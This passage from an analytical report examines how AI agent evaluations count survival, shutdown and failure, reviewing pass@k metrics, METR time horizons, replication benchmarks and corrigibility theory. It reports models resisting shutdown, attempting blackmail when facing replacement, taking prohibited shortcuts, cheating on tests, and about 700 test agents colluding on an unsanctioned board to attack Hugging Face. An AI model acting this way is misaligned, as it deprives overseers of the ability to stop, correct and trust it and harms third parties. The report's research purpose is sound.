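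Role-play could explain part of the drop. At every step, the program prompted each agent for its "thoughts and feelings" and showed it its age, parent and descendants. A language model may respond by writing what a frightened animal in a story would do. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked only when the sentence was there. The researchers took GPT-4o's fall as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real instinct, but a model that plays whatever part the text suggests would behave the same way.

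Agents that turned back may also have thought the task was impossible, because the warning didn't make clear whether they would reach the treasure before they died. Those that crossed lost nothing that mattered for the task, which ended at the treasure. Defining good agency by survival would mean ranking GPT-4o mini above Claude Sonnet 4 on this test, which is hard to accept as a ranking of ability.

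All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) reports on a later project with agents in an open world, including the first outside income they earned themselves, but it does not repeat the treasure test.

### Agents built to survive

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) built a survival drive into three agents, which then played a text adventure. GPT-4o wrote each scene with four possible actions, decided which were fatal, and scored how ethical each was. The agents estimated their chance of surviving each action and chose on that basis. Two were small neural networks, one trained by simulated evolution and the other by a statistical method, and the third was GPT-4o itself. They played 500 scenes at each of three danger levels (2, 5 and 8 out of 10), then 300 test scenes at mixed levels.

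In the first version of the paper, ethical scores fell as danger rose, with correlations of −0.74 for the statistically trained network and −0.88 for GPT-4o. The evolved network's scores also fell, but with only three danger levels to compare, the fall wasn't statistically significant. Waldner and Miikkulainen concluded that agents designed to put survival first are more likely to behave unethically. The July 2025 revision no longer supports this conclusion, because the correlations are close to zero for all three agents.

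Even the original result would have shown little about the agents, because the conflict between ethics and survival was built into the game. The storyteller was instructed to make ethical choices generally harder to reconcile with survival at higher danger levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethical score of choices that led to survival fell from 0.78 at danger level 2 to 0.63 at level 8, while the average for fatal choices rose from 0.65 to 0.79. An agent that always survived could therefore have scored lower on ethics as danger rose without any change in its aims. The scoring guide also gave selfishness 0 out of 100 and altruism 98, so it penalized self-preservation. GPT-4o wrote the scenes, judged the outcomes and played one of the agents, which may be why that agent predicted survival best.

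The design does let an evaluator check whether an agent understood the danger, because each agent estimates its chance of survival before it acts. In the first version, GPT-4o's estimates became less accurate as danger rose, so some of its deaths at the higher levels were probably mistakes. Among the evolved networks, skill at predicting survival was almost uncorrelated with ethical scores.

Some agents follow moral rules even when doing so means they don't survive. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents run by Claude 3.5 Haiku kept to moral rules when resources were scarce, and failed as a group. The same model usually refused to cross the poison. The two results are consistent, since turning back harmed nobody, but we would not have expected both from an agent with a general "survival instinct".

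### Models facing shutdown or replacement

Early evidence on shutdown came from questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback made models express more reluctance to be shut down. But a model's answers may not match what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

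Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The models had to work through a list of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the list. The rates varied widely between models and depended on the wording of the prompt. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that in early trials OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 with one.

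The Google DeepMind interpretability team examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and blamed unclear instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. They concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

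This explanation fits Gemini but not Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that instructions to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93% to 97%. This result doesn't show that Grok 4 was trying to survive, since a model that puts its task above every other instruction would also resist shutdown.

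The best evidence for a survival motive is that, as Chin notes, models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. But a permanent shutdown also prevents the model from returning to finish the task. Scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem would be more informative, because a model would then have a reason to interfere if its goal was to keep running, but not if its goal was only to finish the task.

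Thorstad points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The study shows that some models resist in some circumstances, which is enough to justify testing for resistance, but not that capable models generally protect themselves.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, sixteen models worked in a simulated company and learned that they would be replaced. Chin reports that most of them took harmful steps, such as blackmail, when the researchers removed milder options. By May 2026, additional training had reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models were at or near zero on the original test. The early rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The low rates may also be misleading, because Claude had been much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned as if the situation were real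 than when it suspected a test.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Given a strongly worded goal and evidence that it would soon be replaced, o1 tried to preserve itself in about 2% of tests. Chin says Apollo regarded this as a test of capability. The strong wording was meant to test whether o1 could recognise self-preservation as a strategy, so the 2% isn't an estimate of how often it would try to preserve itself in ordinary work.

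*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a 2026 benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that tests models for self-interest. A model has to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. In one version the model is the software already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model that is only cautious about upgrades should give weight to the costs of switching in both roles. If it exaggerates those costs only when it could be replaced, general caution can't be the explanation.

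Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models also acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be imitating the way people protect each other. If either is right, a model that protects itself isn't necessarily giving its own survival special weight.

### Tests on 2026 models

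Two studies from 2026 used more ordinary tasks and found much lower rates. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or submitting an analysis before the machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

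Each task came in eight versions that mostly differed in one respect at a time, which helps to identify what the models were responding to.

| Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| The instructions call success critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |

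Adding existential language to the critical stakes lowered the rate of shortcuts by half a percentage point. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. Only one of them involved shutting down the machine the agent was working on, while the other two concerned a budget and a software update. The models therefore took shortcuts mainly when a shortcut helped them finish, whether or not their own operation was at stake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to have identified the models' motives. Small differences may also be noise, since each model had three runs for each version of a task.

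They also recorded task completion and shortcut use separately. When the official procedure for the budget task stopped working, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while another model, GLM-5.1, used the prohibited shortcut. A test that counted only finished tasks would make GPT-5.5 look less capable, although it was probably just following the rules.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, interrupted recorded programming sessions with a request to stop. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. Seven models received 63,000 requests in total. They failed to comply with 0.8% of those in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% in the second set.

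The reasons models gave mostly concerned the work or the request. In the second set of tasks, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and 22% put the task first. None of the named categories was about the agent's own survival, though 8% to 17% of responses fell under "other". Another AI model assigned these labels, and Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons don't establish motives. In the first set, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, as more responses said the job was nearly done. A reluctance to leave work unfinished would explain this, but in the second set the rate was lowest near the end.

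In the second set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests to stop when it couldn't check their signatures, and none when it could. Ignoring such a request may therefore be a reasonable response when an agent can't verify who sent it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped much more readily, but that also makes it easier to sabotage. It stopped in 26 of 32 runs where the researchers had hidden a fake request in a file or database, compared with one of 32 for Fable 5.

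Biyani and colleagues tested only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would therefore get a perfect score. They also gave the agents ordinary tasks, so the low rates may not apply to a model that acquired another goal during training.

### Telling inability from indifference

One sentence about a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate by four-fifths, and a signature check reduced Fable 5's non-compliance from 23% to zero. Neither change made the model better or worse at planning, so these rates show what a model does in a particular situation and can't be measures of its ability.

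The same difficulty arises when an agent dies while finishing its task. It may have been unable to survive, it may have ignored its own survival, or it may have correctly decided that the task was worth more. An evaluator who sees only that one run can't tell which. But the three explanations predict different behaviour if the same agent also faces other choices. Suppose an evaluator runs three tests with poison on the map:

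1. The agent's only task is to stay alive, and it has to go around the poison to reach energy.
2. The agent's task is to collect treasure, and the only treasure lies past the poison.
3. The agent can collect one treasure past the poison now, or stay alive and collect ten later on safe ground.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to avoid poison | dies | dies | dies |
| Able to survive, but ignores its survival | lives | dies | dies |
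| Able to survive, and weighs survival by its goal | lives | dies | lives |
| Able to survive, and always puts survival first | lives | lives | lives |

The 2025 simulation was similar to the second test, where the first three agents all die. The version with a safe path showed that the models could reach the treasure, but not that they could avoid poison. Because the warning was explicit, the models that crossed probably had not missed the danger. They may have ignored their survival or weighed it correctly, and only a test like the third could show which.

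Impatience complicates the third test. With a discount factor of 0.5, ten treasures four steps away are worth 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.63, which is less than one treasure now. A very impatient agent would therefore cross the poison, for the same reason that such an agent took the risky job. If the evaluator moves the ten treasures to one step away, they are worth 5, and the impatient agent waits for them, while an agent that ignores its survival still crosses.

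Agents that turn back in the second test need further checks. The evaluator could state that the agent will certainly reach the treasure before it dies, which removes any doubt about whether the task is possible. The evaluator could also replace "you will die" with "your run will end". If an agent turns back much less often with this wording, it was probably responding to the mention of death rather than to the loss of its future.

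An agent that survives a real danger by its own efforts has shown that it can, but if it never tries, like GPT-4.1 at the poison zone, its ability remains unknown. To measure that ability, the evaluator has to make survival the task, as in the first test. Even then, the result covers only the kind of danger tested. An agent that avoids poison it has been warned about may not notice a danger it has to discover for itself.

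## How capability tests for safety count failure and destruction

Most capability tests for AI agents run each task several times and restart the agent and its surroundings before every attempt. An agent that wipes its own disk at the third step scores 0 for that attempt, the same as one that stops and reports that it is stuck, and both start the next attempt fully restored. Restarting keeps tests cheap and their results comparable. The tester still has to decide how to combine the scores from each attempt, and that choice largely determines how much a failure lowers the final score.

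### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is common in code generation, where automatic checks can pick the working program out of a pile of broken ones. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, independently of its other attempts, then

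pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 99.9% on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and 0.1% on pass^10, the chance that all ten do. If every failure were fatal and there were no restarts, an agent with success rate p would complete p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its destruction, or one task for this agent.

| Success per attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 | Average successes before a fatal failure |
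|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% | 9 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% | 99 |

The last three agents have nearly the same pass@10 scores, although the best of them would complete 99 times as many tasks as the worst before a fatal failure.

Pass@k is suited to testing whether a model can do something at all. A fraudster who can fail without consequence needs only one success, so a tester worried about fraud should ask how often a model succeeds at least once in many tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k doesn't bound what the model could do after further training, so even a low score is limited reassurance. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll every month needs pass^k, which measures how often all k tries succeed.

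The two measures can rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 tasks from simulated business workflows and ran each one 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts and second on pass^20.

Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and in all eight attempts 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts only about 2% of the time. It must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

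A tester can estimate either measure from a limited number of runs by checking every possible group of k runs. With five successes in ten runs, 10 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes and 10 contain only failures, so pass^2 is about 22% and pass@2 about 78%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas assume exchangeable trials, which requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A fatal failure breaks this assumption because no agent remains to make the next attempt.

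Neither measure records how bad a failure is. If a fraction q of failures is fatal, the average number of successes before destruction is p/((1 − p)q). For two agents that each succeed half the time, this average is 1 if every failure is fatal and 100 if one in a hundred is. With restarts, the two agents would have identical scores on both measures for every k. A tester could tell them apart with little extra work by recording, after each failed attempt, whether the agent could still continue.

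### Time horizons and unforgiving tasks

The nonprofit METR publishes probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR runs each task six times, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

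In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's assessment in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

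In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The two figures for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, allow a rough estimate. If success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises, the curve through these points reaches 99% at about four minutes. (If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is even shorter.) Two points can't support a precise estimate, but they suggest that the tasks a model can complete half the time may be far longer than the tasks it could be relied on to complete if a single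 failure would end it.

Marcus has a good point about whether to rely on a model. His point matters less for judging whether a model is dangerous. A 50% bar is too high for that purpose, because a system that succeeds at something harmful one time in ten may already be too dangerous.

METR's tasks are also forgiving. Very few of them punish mistakes and none involve other autonomous agents, according to METR's own list of how they differ from real tasks, which the writer Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the measure's growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes doesn't help an agent whose first mistake destroys it. But agents might check their work more carefully if they knew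 that a mistake would be fatal, so their results on forgiving tasks could also understate what they can do.

Allowing restarts after failure can even reverse the ranking of two agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a test has 30 such tasks, ten of each kind, with a 50% chance of success on each mixed one. A bold agent attempts all 30, while a cautious agent can tell which ten it is sure to complete and attempts only those. With restarts, the bold agent completes 15 on average and the cautious one completes 10. If every failure is fatal and the tasks come in random order, the bold agent completes about one on average before it is destroyed, and the cautious one still completes 10.

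The score also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

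Agents may do less well in ordinary work than on tests. The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which includes vague instructions, missing context and other people, and may also include damaging mistakes.

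### Counting failures before the first success

The Survival Game of Zhan and colleagues counts a subject's failures, X, before its first correct answer. In their thought experiment, a species passes if at least one member answers correctly. If its N members answer independently and are equally likely to be right, its chance of passing is pass@N. The final version of the test drops N, because researchers might disagree about its value, and uses the distribution of X instead.

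Zhan and colleagues place a subject at the Limited Level if the average and variance of X, the number of failures, are both infinite, at the Capable Level if only the variance is infinite, and at the Autonomous Level if both are finite. To find a subject's level, they plot the probability of x failures against x. The subject is Limited if the probability falls more slowly than 1/x², Capable if it falls at a rate between 1/x² and 1/x³, and Autonomous if it falls faster than that. By this definition, an autonomous system may sometimes fail but will hardly ever need an enormous number of attempts.

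A simple linear classifier was rated Limited at recognising handwritten digits, a basic neural network Capable, and a network designed for images close to Autonomous. Almost everything else was rated Limited, including image search, web search, recommendations and most uses of language, although the largest language models approached Capable in coding. Larger models did better, and Zhan and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that a language model would need 10²⁶ parameters to reach the Autonomous Level in general tasks, which they say would take 70 years of hardware progress.

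This projection deserves little weight. Zhan and colleagues took each model's ranking of possible next words and counted how many stood above the word a person had written, rather than having the model attempt whole tasks repeatedly. Even a good synonym counted as a failure if it ranked higher. They assume that the number of failures before reaching a particular human answer is proportional to the number before reaching any acceptable answer, and they say they haven't verified this. The infinite averages are also an idealisation, since a finite list of words allows only finitely many failures. The models were early ones, such as Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V2, and agents have since completed software tasks that take people many hours, though METR measures this differently.

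A more basic problem with the Survival Game as a test of survival is that it lets subjects keep trying after they fail. A subject that answers correctly at once in 90% of cases and fails 1,000 times in each of the rest averages 100 failures, with a large variance. A subject that always fails exactly once averages 1, with no variance, so it counts as far more intelligent. But if the first wrong answer is fatal, the first subject survives 90% of the time and the second always dies. The game measures how efficiently a subject searches when it can survive wrong answers. That is useful for evaluating a theorem prover but could be badly misleading for a bomb disposal robot.

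### Tests of whether an agent could keep itself going

Safety researchers test survival directly, but as a dangerous ability rather than a mark of good agency. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 report by ARC Evals (now METR), defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. An agent that could do all this might be very hard to switch off. The team tested four simple agents on twelve related tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

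*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running copies on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, or on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), success on component tasks of this kind rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

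These results don't mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping. The tests measure components in simplified, controlled settings, and an agent would have to get through all of them in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete the sequence 13% of the time. With ten separate attempts, its chance of at least one success would be 75%. The danger therefore depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the first failure alerts the operators and they stop all further attempts, the agent's chance of escaping stays at 13%. Good monitoring in effect makes failure fatal for an agent that is trying to escape, and its designers should presumably want that.

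A higher score may also reflect an easier test. In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that agents built on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, produced a running copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. But the agents already had access to the files and the computer they needed, which made the task much easier than overcoming the obstacles AISI included.

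In all of these tests, the researchers tell the agent what to do, so the results don't show whether it would try to keep itself running without being told to.

### Three systems and one set of jobs

A definition of capability that included survival would change the scores of some systems much more than others. Take ten jobs worth one point each. Six are safe, and each of the last four has an 80% chance of destroying an agent that attempts it before the agent can finish. Three systems have the same skills but behave differently:

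- The compliant system receives an order after the fifth job to shut down for good, and obeys.
- The expendable system is one of 100 copies. It attempts every job, and if it is destroyed, another copy takes over.
- The cautious system does the six safe jobs and declines the others.

The table has one column for each of the three readings of the claim that survival belongs in the definition. The middle column uses the strong form of the second reading, with the minimum chance of survival set at 90%.

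| System | Survival matters only as a means (points) | Survival is a condition (points) | Survival is the aim (chance of surviving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | excluded | 0% |
| Expendable, judged as one copy | 6.25 | excluded | 0.16% |
| Expendable, judged as a group | almost 10 | almost 10 | almost 100% |
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 100% |

### The system that accepts shutdown

The compliant system comes last in every column, although it did exactly what its operators wanted. Even its ordinary points score is lower, because the score is based on a log of finished jobs, which doesn't include the fact that nobody wanted the other five jobs done.

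Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) named such behaviour in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent cooperates when its operators try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. One method they examined adds a correction to the agent's score when it shuts down, equal to the further points it could have expected from carrying on. The compliant system could have expected another 1.25 points from attempting the remaining jobs, so its score for obeying would be 5 + 1.25 = 6.25, and it would have nothing to gain by resisting. An evaluator could use the same correction to avoid marking an agent down for obedience.

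The method has gaps as a design for agents. Soares and his co-authors found that an agent with this correction has no reason to keep its off switch working or to make sure that any successor it builds will obey. They concluded that none of the proposals they considered was satisfactory.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) describes an agent with a positive reason to accept shutdown. A robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of benefiting a person by 10 and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action would help and can switch the robot off if it wouldn't, the average value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is therefore the best way for the robot to pursue its goal, even though it has a 40% chance of being switched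 off. This result depends on the person's judgment, because if they decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act. A definition of capable agency that required a 90% chance of survival would count the robot's best choice as a failure.

Making agents more patient would not solve the problem, because the patience that makes an agent look after itself can also make it harder to stop. Patience made the agent choose the safe job over the risky one. But Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that, under fairly modest assumptions, more patient agents will give up more to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button.

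### One copy among many

As a group, the expendable system finishes nearly every job and loses 16 copies on average. If the chance of destruction in each dangerous job rose from 80% to 90%, the group would lose about 36 copies and still finish nearly every job, so its score would reflect little of the added risk to each copy. If the jobs were harmful, a tester who judged a single copy by its survival would conclude that the expendable system was the weakest of the three, when it would be the most dangerous.

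Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, not to survive. METR describes some that ran experiments likely to ruin their own task or end their own run, because the results would help the others.

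Many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose in terms of their own goals. At least one still had a large budget left, but others persuaded it to go ahead. Agents near the end of their runs also passed on their work. The agent that had set up the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others.

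The harm therefore didn't depend on any particular agent lasting, but it seemed to depend on enough agents running at once, and perhaps on a few organisers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended together, including those of all the main attack coordinators METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. METR also says the attack had produced little of use to the agents, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators. METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that those agents were often unreliable.

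The incident also undermines the usual method of testing agents by restarting them. Pass@k assumes that one attempt leaves nothing behind for the next, but later agents used what earlier ones had learned and left on the message board. METR thinks the group reached some goals that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A tester who measured each agent separately and applied the formula for independent attempts would have missed this.

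### The system that declines

The cautious system ranks first if survival is the aim, but an agent that declined every job would tie with it. On the ordinary points score, the cautious system looks slightly weaker than one copy of the expendable system. The difference would be much larger with restarts. The cautious system would still score 6, while a system that attempted every job would average 6 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8 and could reach 10 if the tester counted its best result for each job over many attempts.

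An agent that declines tasks may score low because it lacks the ability, judges the risk too high, objects to the task, or is hiding what it can do. Confusing these would be a serious mistake in a safety test, because an agent that refuses in the test may agree later under different instructions. One solution is to test a version that refuses less. METR had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can also record refusals separately from failed attempts and check whether the agent declines the tasks it would have failed. An agent that can pick out these tasks has a valuable skill that neither pass@k nor pass^k measures.

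### How the definition would move safety thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which they are supposed to add protections or hold back a model's release. The choice of measure can greatly change when a model reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% score over ten attempts. Under pass@10, which requires at least one success in ten, a model reaches it by succeeding in 6.7% of single attempts. Under pass^10, which requires all ten to succeed, it needs a 93.3% success rate. A model could therefore go from rarely succeeding to succeeding in over 90% of attempts without reaching the pass^10 threshold.

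Early thresholds for replication were deliberately sensitive. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and set its warning level at passing half of the tasks. If every failure were fatal, an agent with a 10% success rate would be destroyed about nine times for each task it completed, so it would not count as capable under a definition that required survival. Anthropic was right not to apply such a definition, because the thresholds were meant to give a warning before the model became reliable.

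A survival requirement makes more sense in a threshold for trusting a system with a task. Before an agent runs a power station, the station's operators should want a high pass^k and very few irreversible failures. They would be right to count a fatal error against the agent however many easy tasks it had completed. They would need to exempt authorised shutdowns, or the agent could improve its score by resisting them.

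Some developers already treat that kind of resistance as a risk. Google DeepMind expanded its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. If DeepMind also used a capability score that rewarded staying in operation, a model that learned to avoid shutdown would score higher and move closer to the framework's danger threshold. Training models to raise that score would then train them towards the behaviour the framework is meant to catch.
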